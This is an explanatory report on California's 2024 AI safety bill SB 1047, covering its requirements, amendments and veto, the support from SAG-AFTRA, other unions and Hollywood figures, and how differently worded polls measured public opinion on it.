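# Hollywood, Labor and Public Polling in Support of California's SB 1047

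## The bill and the two camps in 2024

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote it. Both houses of the legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Before the veto, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 125 people from the entertainment industry urged Newsom to sign it, and most published polls found majority support. Other states had passed AI laws by then, on matters such as disclosure and discrimination, but *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), an overview for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, judged that none had caused as much controversy.

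### What the bill required

The bill applied to "covered models". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined these as models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, where that computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. The bill also applied to companies that fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further on additional data, if this took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would change only with inflation. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi stressed that developers below those dollar amounts had almost no duties under the bill, apart from some whistleblower rules, and that only another law could change this.

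In June 2024, no known model was large enough for the bill to cover. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that month, described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

The harms the bill covered were also extreme. "Critical harm" meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a crime. Other harms of comparable gravity counted too. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

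Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm, what safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and give the attorney general the full version on request. Before releasing the model, it had to run the tests and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model. Each year from 2026 it had to hire an independent auditor, and a senior executive had to sign a statement of compliance. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model.

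SB 1047 would have required a developer to be able to promptly stop training a model and shut down every copy it controlled. Critics called this requirement a "kill switch". Anyone can download and run an open model, but the developer would have had no duty to be able to shut down copies on other people's machines, because it no longer controlled them.

The whistleblower provisions barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who warned the attorney general or the state's labor commissioner of a violation or an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protections also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks. Developers had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints and send a monthly update to anyone who used it.

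The attorney general would enforce the bill and could sue for damages or ask a court for an injunction. Developers could be fined for breaking the safety rules only if a violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The fine could be up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for a later one. For a model that only just passed the $100 million threshold, those limits would be about $10 million and $30 million. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its safety plan, how faithfully it had followed the plan, and how the plan compared with those of similar companies.

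Smaller parts of the bill required operators of large computing clusters to verify the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and prepared for the creation of CalCompute, a public cluster for researchers and startups. The bill's safety rules did not address copies of actors' voices and faces, copyright or job losses, so the reasons for its support in Hollywood are less obvious than they may seem.

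### The August amendments

Wiener announced a large set of amendments on August 15, 2024, after months of industry objections. Some pollsters asked about the bill before then, when it was stricter than the version that reached the governor. The table compares the version the Assembly committee considered in June with the final one.

| | June 2024 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" that they will not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | "Reasonable care" to avoid producing one |
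| New state bodies | Frontier Model Division, under a five-member Board of Frontier Models | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models, no Division |
| Yearly filing | Certification to the Division, with criminal penalties for perjury | Statement to the attorney general, with civil penalties only |
| Outside audits | From 2028, by auditors with the Division's accreditation | From 2026, every year |
| Fine-tuned models | Covered from 3 × 10^25 operations | Covered only if the fine-tuning also cost over $10 million |
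| Remedies named in the text | Deletion of the model, full shutdown | Injunction and damages, with no mention of deletion or shutdown |

The Frontier Model Division would have been a new regulator for AI. Under the June text, it would have collected developers' certifications, accredited auditors, advised the attorney general on possible violations and charged fees to fund itself. Wiener dropped it because stakeholders worried about too much institutional overhead, according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary on the campaign's website. Most of its remaining work went to the Government Operations Agency, an existing department, which would write the rules on thresholds and audits. The enlarged board would have to approve the threshold rules. Poll respondents who liked or disliked the idea of a new AI regulator were therefore judging something that the final bill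 did not contain.

The change from "assurance" to "care" is harder for outsiders to see, but lawyers on both sides cared about it. The first wording required a developer to vouch for a result. Reasonable care, the ordinary standard of negligence law, requires a developer to act as a careful company would.

In a statement quoted in Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), Wiener conceded that the amendments did not give every stakeholder everything it had asked for, but said that they addressed industry's core concerns. Kohler reported that some advocates of regulation complained that the result was a watered-down compromise. The California Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, still opposed the bill. A week later, it told legislators in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that the bill was "fundamentally flawed" and that no amount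 of clarification could fix it.

### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The Senate passed it on May 21 by 32 votes to 1, according to the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which heard the bill on June 18. After the August amendments, the Assembly passed it on August 28 by 48 to 16, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. The bill went to Newsom on September 9, and he vetoed it on September 29, according to the official history reproduced in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

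Two releases from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, give vote counts that differ slightly from the official ones. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* put the Assembly vote at 49 to 15, while the official count is 48 to 16. The next release, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, put the last Senate vote at 29 to 9, while the official count is 30 to 9. Neither difference affects the outcome. The change within the Senate is more significant, because votes against the bill rose from one in May to nine in August, even though the August text was milder.

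### Supporters and opponents

Three outside organizations co-sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped write and promote it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. Encode Justice was a youth-led group that campaigned on AI policy. Economic Security California Action focused on economic policy and corporate power. Its director, Teri Olle, welcomed the Assembly vote by calling for holding "Big Tech accountable", while Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, spoke of increasingly powerful models and critical harm. From the start, the coalition argued both that AI could be dangerous and that some companies had too much power, and voters could accept either argument without the other.

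The scientific case for the bill came mainly from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for their work on the methods behind modern AI. Hinton wanted "legislation with real teeth". Bengio called the bill "a bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it let developers design their own tests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, several former OpenAI employees and the editorial board of the *Los Angeles Times* also supported it. The actors' union and its allies joined them late in the campaign.

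Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did the Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress. The companies argued that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI, not the building of models, because rules on development would slow innovation and weaken California against its competitors. OpenAI added that the federal government should handle weapons and national security. The California Chamber of Commerce also asked for a national approach, and noted that many of its members had signed voluntary safety commitments with the White House. Wiener cited the same commitments in the bill's defense, saying it only wrote into law what the largest companies had already promised to do. If he was right, the companies objected less to the precautions than to having a court enforce them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection largely agreed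 with Wiener in June, finding the requirements "not onerous" and broadly in line with what developers claimed to be doing.

Both camps included people who did not fit the apparent divide between the AI industry and everyone else. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would have been subject to the bill. It proposed amendments, some of which were adopted, and in August judged that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. It estimated that serious misuse of AI might be only one to three years away, and doubted that Congress or the market would deal with the danger in time. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, announced his support for the bill the same month.

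The bill's opponents included at least nine of California's Democratic members of Congress, among them Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, who represented San Francisco, and Ro Khanna, whose district is in Silicon Valley. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected that the science of AI safety was too immature to support the bill's requirements, and that the bill addressed hypothetical dangers while misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs were already real. Wiener replied that other bills addressed many of those problems.

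Academics were also split. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was chief AI scientist at Meta, opposed the bill, as did Andrew Ng, a well-known AI entrepreneur and teacher. Fei-Fei Li, the codirector of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, warned that it would "stifle innovation" and "shackle open-source development", because nobody would build on a model that its maker might switch off. Kohler noted that Li was reportedly developing an AI startup of her own. The final text weakens Li's objection because the shutdown duty covered only models under the developer's control, but a university laboratory that used a model through the developer's servers would still lose access in a shutdown.

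Much of the dispute was about whether the largest models could cause a catastrophe, and whether the federal government would act if they could. Few members of the public had studied either question.

### Evidence of public support

Endorsements, polls and political outcomes each give only partial evidence of what Californians thought of the bill. An endorsement is good evidence of what an organization's leaders or a letter's signatories wanted, but much weaker evidence of the views of members who weren't consulted. Legislative votes and later elections have real consequences, but many other things affect them. Polls measure public opinion most directly, but most people had probably never heard of SB 1047 before an interviewer described it, so the description could have had a large effect on their answers.

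Several of the polls sampled likely voters rather than all adults or all registered voters. Likely voters are respondents the pollster expects to vote, usually based on their stated plans or voting history. The margin of error is how far chance alone would usually move a result if the pollster drew another random sample. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* people, it is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) at the customary 95 percent level, or roughly 3 percentage points for 1,000 respondents and 4.4 for 500. It does not account for slanted wording or an unrepresentative sample. Net support is the percentage in favor minus the percentage against. If 60 percent favor a bill and 25 percent oppose it, net support is 35 points, and with 1,000 respondents the margin of error on that figure is about 5 points, because both percentages can move. Strictly, a push poll is a campaign call disguised as a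 survey. The term is also used more loosely, in the sense relevant to SB 1047, for a survey question worded to move respondents toward one answer.

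## The actors' union, other labor groups and the Hollywood appeals

SAG-AFTRA, the union of about 160,000 actors, announcers and other performers, publicly backed SB 1047 less than three weeks before the veto. On September 10, 2024, it posted on X urging its members to support the bill, and a day later the technology news site The Verge published the union's letter to Newsom. The fullest account of the performers' campaign is in two Verge articles by the journalist Garrison Lovely, *One of California's most influential unions weighs in on AI safety bill* (Lovely, 2024) and *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* (Lovely, 2024).

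### SAG-AFTRA's letter

The union drew partly on its members' own experience, telling Newsom that it knew "all too well the potential dangers that AI poses" and citing the theft of performers' likenesses and deepfake pornography, in which AI puts a real person into a sexual image or video without consent. It also said that the bill itself would require developers to test for and guard against disasters such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or the development of a bioweapon. The union concluded that policymakers had a responsibility to protect "our members and the public" and called SB 1047 "a measured first step".

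SB 1047 would have done nothing about deepfakes or stolen likenesses, and people's misuse of AI to copy an actor's face is not evidence that a model could help someone build a weapon. The members' experience does support a more modest claim, that companies release AI products before anyone has set limits on their misuse, and that the people harmed must then fight for protection. Scott Alexander, who supported the bill and writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thought the letter sounded like it came from a union that feared for its members' voices and jobs and would back almost any law against AI.

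Lovely called SAG-AFTRA's support for SB 1047 the first time the union had backed an AI bill not directly related to its industry. In 2024 the union was tracking 18 other state and federal AI bills, most of them on entertainment matters such as digital replicas (AI copies of a performer's voice or appearance), deepfakes and copyright. The union sought a direct benefit from those bills that it could not expect from SB 1047.

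SAG-AFTRA put its main effort in Sacramento that summer into the two digital replica bills rather than SB 1047. Its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, called one of them, AB 2602, "one of our top legislative priorities", according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024). SAG-AFTRA later reported that its secretary-treasurer, Joely Fisher, had lobbied the governor's office for the replica bills and that a vice president, Jodi Long, had testified for one of them before a Senate committee.

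It is uncertain how far the union's 160,000 members agreed with their leaders about SB 1047, and Lovely reports no vote or survey of them. Many members certainly cared about AI. AI was perhaps the biggest obstacle to settling their 118-day strike in 2023, through which they won a rule requiring studios to get a performer's informed consent before creating a digital replica. Jason George, an actor on *Grey's Anatomy* who sat on the union's board and its negotiating team, told Lovely that performers were "the canaries in the coal mine", which was why "our membership is so vocal". But the strike was about pay, consent and jobs, so members could have joined it over digital replicas without having any opinion on whether the state should make AI developers test for bioweapons.

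### Other labor groups

The Service Employees International Union (SEIU), which has nearly 2 million members, already supported the bill when SAG-AFTRA's letter appeared, according to Lovely. The co-sponsors' press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024), names three more labor organizations: the food and retail workers' union UFCW, the Iron Workers, and the California Federation of Labor Unions, the state's umbrella body for unions.

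The release gives no reasons for any of these endorsements. The federation's later demands suggest what concerns it, but not what it was thinking in 2024. *Labor unions urge Gov. Gavin Newsom, California lawmakers to rein in artificial intelligence* reports that the federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, was among the union leaders who urged Newsom to stop employers from using AI to replace or spy on workers. SB 1047 dealt with neither problem. Its protections for whistleblowers at AI companies were closer to unions' usual concerns, but they covered a small and mostly well-paid workforce.

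Tim Friedlander, president of the National Association of Voice Actors, also wrote to Newsom on September 19, jointly with a fellow of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group. They asked him to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, a bill on the disclosure of AI training data. They argued that the technology industry had failed to regulate itself, that public trust in AI had fallen sharply, and that the state could regulate AI without stopping innovation. They did not rest their case on AI copying, although voice actors are among the workers most exposed to it.

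Women's groups reasoned similarly. The National Organization for Women (NOW), which had campaigned against deepfake pornography, sent Newsom a letter at about the same time as SAG-AFTRA. Its president, Christian Nunes, told Lovely that the bill was part of a broader project to hold Big Tech accountable. Several of these organizations saw SB 1047 as a chance to establish that the state could regulate AI companies at all, and they may have cared less about the particular disasters named in the bill.

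### The Hollywood letter

On September 17, Newsom visited SAG-AFTRA's headquarters in Los Angeles and signed the two digital replica bills beside the union's president, Fran Drescher. AB 2602 restricts contracts that let a company use a digital replica in place of a performer's own work. These contracts must include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and the performer must have been represented by a lawyer or a union. AB 1836 bars the use of a dead performer's digital replica without the estate's consent. At the signing, Drescher was already arguing more broadly that AI threatened "workers in all fields" and that no technology should enter society without "extreme caution".

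A week later, on September 24, more than 125 people from film, television and music released an open letter asking Newsom to sign SB 1047 as well. They began by saying they were "genuinely grateful" for the laws he had just approved. Performers who had just won protection for their own faces and voices could more credibly present their next request as unselfish, and they wrote that SB 1047 was "not about protecting artists" but "about protecting everyone". This described the bill accurately, but it does not show why each person signed, since an actor who feared losing work to AI might welcome any new burden on AI companies.

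The signatories relied on other people's expertise for their claims about the danger. They wrote that serious dangers from AI were no longer "the stuff of science fiction", and that many leading engineers and academics disagreed with the bill's "billionaire opponents", who called such fears fantastical. They cited a statement that around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had issued two weeks earlier, first reported in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Those employees believed that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain and critical infrastructure easier to attack. The performers wrote that SB 1047 "would implement the safeguards these industry insiders are asking for", in a passage reproduced by the trade publication Deadline.

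Relying on the employees' statement was a sensible way for people without technical training to argue, and the signatories did not claim expertise. But their letter adds nothing to the evidence about the danger, which was only as strong as that statement. Other experts, including some at the same companies, thought the bill was a mistake.

The signatories then cited the bill's large majorities in the legislature and a poll in which 77 percent of Californians approved of it, and asked why Governor Newsom would not sign. They ended by appealing to him as his own voters, writing, "We are your supporters. We voted for you." They said they wanted to keep believing that he would stand up for everyone, "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants".

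The signatories' identities mattered most in these appeals, because several had supported or worked with Newsom. J.J. Abrams, the director and co-creator of *Lost*, had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign. Mark Hamill, Shonda Rhimes and Alyssa Milano had backed him in the 2021 recall election, and Jane Fonda had worked with him against oil drilling. Newsom had supporters on the other side too. The investor Ron Conway, who according to Astral Codex Ten apparently lobbied against SB 1047, had personally given $200,000 to the campaign against the recall.

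An anonymous person in contact with the performers told Lovely that some suspected the signing ceremony was a distraction, while others trusted Newsom to do the right thing. Those who were suspicious felt "Newsom has played them" by signing the replica bills with great fanfare, so that people would think he had approved every AI bill actors cared about, and that he would then veto "the big one". The timing fits the suspicion, and Fortune (2024) was then describing SB 1047 as the most momentous of some three dozen AI bills still awaiting his decision. But Newsom had good reasons to sign the replica bills anyway, because an influential union had made them a priority and the Senate had approved AB 2602 by 37 votes to 1. Nobody has produced evidence that he meant to mislead the actors.

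### Signatories and organizers

Besides those already named, the signatories included the directors Ava DuVernay, Judd Apatow and Adam McKay, the actors Pedro Pascal, Jessica Chastain, Mahershala Ali and Alec Baldwin, the songwriter Diane Warren and the musician Grimes. The SAG-AFTRA leaders who signed were Drescher, Crabtree-Ireland, Fisher and 12 members of the national board, among them Sean Astin and Rosie O'Donnell.

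Lovely's anonymous source said that one of the signatories wrote the letter, but did not say which one. Lovely took this as a sign of genuine enthusiasm. The bill's co-sponsors also sought support in Hollywood. One of them, Encode Justice, recruited more than 100 SAG-AFTRA members, according to Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill. The campaign's website had a page for creators and influencers, *Help spread the word!*, which offered talking points, draft scripts and feedback on videos. Both accounts can be true, because a professional campaign can find willing people and help them speak without inventing their opinions, but the support was less spontaneous than it looked.

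In a press release five days after the letter's release, the co-sponsors counted "180+ artists (primarily from Hollywood)" without explaining the increase. Most likely more people signed after September 24, though the co-sponsors may also have included artists who had endorsed the bill only in their own posts or videos.

Even if all 180 signers belonged to SAG-AFTRA, they would have been about one in 900 of its members. They were also self-selected, and the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024) described many of them as vocal Democrats. Nobody could use such a group to estimate what share of Californians wanted the bill. Newsom could learn from the letter that some of his allies cared enough to press him in public.

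### Mark Ruffalo's appeals

Mark Ruffalo, who plays the Hulk in Marvel's films, appealed to Newsom before and after the veto. In a video he asked the governor to "do the right thing" and said, "Don't bow to the billionaires." The Daily Dot's *Hollywood calls on Newsom to sign latest California AI bill* (2024) reports that he also warned on Instagram, alongside the video, that AI could assist terrorist attacks, take people's jobs and create deepfakes. SB 1047 targeted only the first of these, and only if the attack was catastrophic. His statement accompanying the Hollywood letter was milder and closer to the bill. He said it was "only sensible" to put "a modicum of oversight on a new technology" before it did harm.

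After the veto, Ruffalo and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt wrote an essay for TIME, *Governor Newsom's Veto on the AI Bill Was a Mistake* (Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt). They acknowledged that AI threatened actors' livelihoods, but called other risks "even more alarming" and again cited the AI employees' statement. They summarized the bill's main requirements and, as in the Hollywood letter, gave the 77 percent figure and then asked why the governor would refuse to sign.

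Their answer was "Follow the money." Technology companies and investors had hired expensive lobbyists, who argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and Newsom had repeated the argument. Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt replied that safety rules would push companies to innovate in safety. They compared AI to PFAS, the long-lasting "forever chemicals" in non-stick pans and packaging, whose makers had fought off regulation by stressing their economic value. The comparison is good in that a harm may be impossible to reverse by the time everyone accepts it, but it is weaker in that people can now measure the damage from PFAS, while the disasters that SB 1047 addressed were still forecasts. The two actors wrote that the veto might not lead directly to a catastrophe but probably left people "substantially less safe", like a driver without a seat belt.

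Ruffalo was a prominent voice in this campaign, but there is little sign that he led it. At least 11 SAG-AFTRA members had posted in support of the bill before the Hollywood letter appeared, including Gordon-Levitt, Astin, Milano and Piper Perabo. The co-sponsors offered reporters interviews with five artists, all of them union officers or board members except Ruffalo. He or Gordon-Levitt may have drafted the Hollywood letter, since their essay shares several of its phrases, but they could as easily have borrowed those phrases from the letter, which both had signed.

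### Dean Ball's objection

The day after the veto, Ball attacked the actors' part in the campaign in *What Comes After SB 1047?*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The actors "did not know much about catastrophic risk from AI", he wrote, and some of them dismissed the possibility but supported the bill anyway. He argued that they shared a general dislike of technology, and of AI in particular, and would favor anything that hurt it. He worried more that the AI safety movement, which he respected, would ally itself with unions and other critics of technology and become one more left-wing cause.

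The comedian Adam Conover comes closest to the supporter Ball described. In a video for the bill, Conover called himself "a big critic of AI" and dismissed much of the talk of a robot uprising as "fluff and BS and marketing". But he also said that the billionaires who run the industry were causing "real risks they are not doing enough to prevent". His position is coherent, because someone can dismiss the idea of a model acting on its own and still fear the people who might use one as a weapon. The bill covered both risks.

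Other performers fit the description less well. Astin sent Newsom a detailed letter arguing that the state still needed SB 1047 because no other bill sought to regulate "the largest of the large language models and computer clusters". Ball complained in the same essay that the bill's rules for data centers had received almost no public discussion, yet Astin brought up the clusters unprompted. George compared Hinton, who had left Google to warn about AI, to the physicist in the film *Oppenheimer*. He also told Lovely that he was "not afraid of AI" and only wanted guardrails. Gordon-Levitt had a longer history with the subject. Alexander described him as a long-time effective altruist, a member of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has made AI risk one of its main causes. His wife, Tasha McCauley, had sat on OpenAI's board.

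The Hollywood letter also mentions AI's "dazzling potential" to do good, which suggests that the signers didn't hate the technology. But anyone trying to persuade Newsom, who was proud of California's AI industry, would have written something similar. Lovely's anonymous source said that many of the celebrities had read the whole bill, though the source was not neutral.

Ball was therefore wrong about several of the most visible performers, though he did not name the ones he had in mind. He may still have been right about many of the rest. Astin, George and Gordon-Levitt spoke in public because they had something to say about the bill, so they are a poor guide to what the other signatories knew. Ruffalo's mixture of terrorism, jobs and deepfakes may have been more typical. A person who would support any restriction on AI is not expressing a view about this one, so such motives make the endorsements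 weaker evidence of public concern over catastrophe, though they have no bearing on the bill's merits.

Alexander was less troubled than Ball by the prospect of new allies. He thought that concerns about AI's immediate harms and its extreme risks had begun to converge, and that opposing some Silicon Valley billionaires had made safety advocates more credible on the left.

### Later campaigns on AI law

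The TIME essay ended with a promise that the actors would "fight in greater numbers" the next time similar legislation came up. Much of the performers' work on AI law in 2025 more directly concerned their own trade. In March, SAG-AFTRA (2025) joined the sponsors of AB 412, a bill to make developers disclose the copyrighted material they use to train generative AI. KQED's *Hollywood Actors Take the Fight Against AI to Sacramento* quotes its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, as saying that it "merely provides the copyright holder with notice". In October, TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action 'Against AI Abuse'* reported that Astin, by then the union's president, had welcomed a new state law on performers' likenesses. Copyright measures had a disappointing year in Sacramento, and Politico described entertainment workers pleading with lawmakers to protect their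 industry before AI-generated films and music put them out of work.

Gordon-Levitt criticized AI companies for training on creative work without permission or payment, and in October 2025 he also attacked Newsom for vetoing AB 1064, a bill unrelated to actors' pay. The bill, also by Bauer-Kahan, would have kept AI chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure that the chatbots would not hold sexual conversations or encourage self-harm. In a video that mxdwn reported, Gordon-Levitt said Newsom was "too scared" to sign it because technology companies had just set up large political funds to use against candidates who might regulate AI. Bauer-Kahan planned to reintroduce the bill in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Faces Pressure Campaign Over AI Chatbots' Child Safety* (2025).

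## What the polls asked and what they found

At least eight polls between May and September 2024 asked about SB 1047 or described it without naming it, and seven of them found majority support. Co-sponsors of the bill commissioned two of the seven. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund hired David Binder Research for a California survey, and Economic Security Project Action hired the online pollster YouGov for a national one. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favors AI regulation, ran three alone and a fourth with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill. The Latino Community Foundation, a California nonprofit, ran the seventh. The eighth poll, which the firm Bold Decision conducted and the California Chamber of Commerce promoted, found more opposition than support.

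| Poll | Dates in 2024 | Sample | Margin of error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder, for a co-sponsor | May 18–22 | 800 likely California voters | ±3.5 | 77% support |
| AIPI | July 9 | 1,000 California voters | ±5.2 | 59% support, 20% oppose |
| AIPI | August 4–5 | 1,000 California voters | ±4.9 | 65% support, 25% oppose |
| Bold Decision, promoted by the Chamber | August 9–12 | 1,005 likely California voters | ±3.09 | 28% support, 46% oppose |
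| AIPI | Late August | California voters | ±4.2 | 70% support |
| Latino Community Foundation | By mid-September | 902 Latino voters in California | ±3.3 | 75% support |
| YouGov, for a co-sponsor | September 11–13 | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | ±3.1 | 78% support, 12% oppose; 80% want Newsom to sign |
| AIPI with Ball | September 13–14 | 1,018 likely California voters | ±3.5 | 62% support, 25% oppose |

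The first four polls predate Wiener's amendments of August 15.

### Three descriptions of one bill

David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) described a proposal to make companies test the most powerful AI systems before release. If a test showed that a system could cause a catastrophe, such as shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or the attorney general could hold it accountable. Among all respondents, 77 percent supported the proposal, including 55 percent who supported it strongly. Among Republicans, 73 percent supported it. The question fairly described the bill's main duties, but it mentioned no costs or objections, and few people would object to reasonable safeguards against biological weapons. Support rose to 82 percent after respondents heard more details of the legislation.

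AIPI's July questionnaire, published as the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), named the bill and gave arguments from both sides. AIPI first told respondents that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken precautions. It then described supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and opponents' warnings that the bill would create red tape, push companies out of California and hit small and open-source developers hardest. It also described opponents as accusing supporters of "fear mongering", which may have made the opponents sound less reasonable than they were. Even so, respondents were given a substantive argument against the bill, and support was 18 points lower than in the Binder poll.

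*California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) lists the Chamber poll's questions in order, starting with those on the benefits of AI. Respondents read that experts expected AI to bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years, and 80 percent then said it was important for the state to lead the industry. Next they read that SB 1047 would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", and that the agency could fine "small startup companies" tens of millions of dollars for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats". They also read that some people thought the bill would drive investment and jobs out of the state. The question included no argument for the bill and did not mention safety tests or catastrophes. After reading this description, 28 percent supported the bill, 46 percent opposed it and 26 percent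 were neutral.

AIPI finished its second poll four days before Bold Decision began the Chamber's. Net support was +40 in AIPI's poll and −18 in the Chamber's, a difference of 58 points with a margin of error of about 10. Neither chance nor any event that week could plausibly explain the gap. The warning about companies leaving California cannot explain it either, because AIPI's July question included that warning too and net support was still +39. The likelier causes are the Chamber poll's description of the bill, its omission of the arguments in favor, and the question about jobs and investment that came just before.

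### The dispute over the Chamber poll

The Chamber promoted the result just before the legislature's final votes, and Politico's California newsletter reported it before the Chamber had published the full questions. Lovely obtained the questions and printed the central one in The American Prospect. Wiener told him it was the most "manipulative push poll question" he had ever seen and said, "It describes a made-up bill no one is authoring." Teri Olle, whose organization co-sponsored the bill, called the poll "questionable at best and devious at worst." A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill thought the question was "really badly biased" and was surprised that it had produced only 46 percent opposition.

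Denise Davis replied for the Chamber that the question came directly from language in the bill and highlighted its financial penalties. She was partly right. When Bold Decision did its interviews, the bill would still have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and fines could reach tens of millions of dollars. But the bill's $100 million threshold excluded small startups, and disobeying a bureaucrat was not enough for a fine. A month later, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) listed the range of developers covered among the points opponents had misstated. By the time the Chamber promoted the poll, Wiener had removed the Division from the bill.

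Rosenblatt wrote in his summary that voters felt "great concern" that laws like SB 1047 would hurt jobs and the economy, but none of the five questions he printed asked whether voters had this concern. The fourth question only told respondents that some people thought such laws would have this effect.

The same strategist considered AIPI's question "much fairer" because it at least tried to balance the arguments. Supporters did not apply that standard to the Binder poll, which, like the Chamber's, presented only one side. The Chamber's poll was more misleading because its description was inaccurate, while the Binder poll's was accurate. But neither poll shows what voters would think after hearing a debate.

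### The joint poll

AIPI was also open to suspicion. It says it uses polling to "pressure lawmakers to take action", and according to its *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage*, it had run an earlier survey on SB 294, Wiener's first AI bill, with Encode Justice, which later co-sponsored SB 1047. In September its director, Daniel Colson, answered critics of its earlier polls by writing a questionnaire with Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. Astral Codex Ten called this an "adversarial collaboration", a term for a study that rivals design together so that both will accept the result.

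Their first question listed the bill's safety protocols, audits, certifications, new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. It then gave the opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power in a few companies by harming open-source AI, followed by the supporters' warning about cyberattacks and biological weapons. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reported that 62 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. Net support was +37, 55 points above the Chamber's figure and almost the same as in AIPI's own polls. Because Ball helped word the question, this is the best single estimate of how Californians reacted to a short account of the bill. However, the opposing argument in the question was one that mattered to AI specialists, and it did not concern jobs.

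Later questions gave more of the opponents' case, and the supporters' side did less well:

| What respondents considered | For | Against | Net | Democrats for | Republicans for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bill, with one argument from each side | 62% | 25% | +37 | 68% | 53% |
| Fuller arguments from both sides | 54% | 28% | +26 | 61% | 46% |
| Prominent backers and critics, with their arguments | 48% | 33% | +15 | 50% | 47% |

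The last question named supporters, including Hinton, Bengio, Musk, the *Los Angeles Times* and the service employees' union, and critics, including Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed. Democrats became much less favorable between the second question and the third, while Republicans' views barely changed, and the gap between the parties almost disappeared. Pelosi and Breed are Democrats, and Musk had endorsed Donald Trump, so many respondents probably based their answers on the names.

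The fall from 62 to 48 percent overstates how many people changed their minds. The first question asked whether respondents supported the bill, but the others asked which side they agreed with more, and someone can support a bill while finding its critics persuasive. The third question also added the argument that the bill would burden startups, so the poll cannot separate the effect of that argument from the effect of naming who was on each side. Still, when voters heard who was on each side, which is closer to what they would hear in a real campaign, fewer than half sided with the bill's backers.

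Wording also shaped answers about whether the state should act. In the Chamber poll, 51 percent said AI policy was best handled by the federal government, and 25 percent said by the state. In the joint poll, 47 percent wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 34 percent wanted only federal rules. These findings are compatible, since a person can prefer a national law but still want a state law if Congress doesn't pass one.

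### Sampling error and the apparent rise in support

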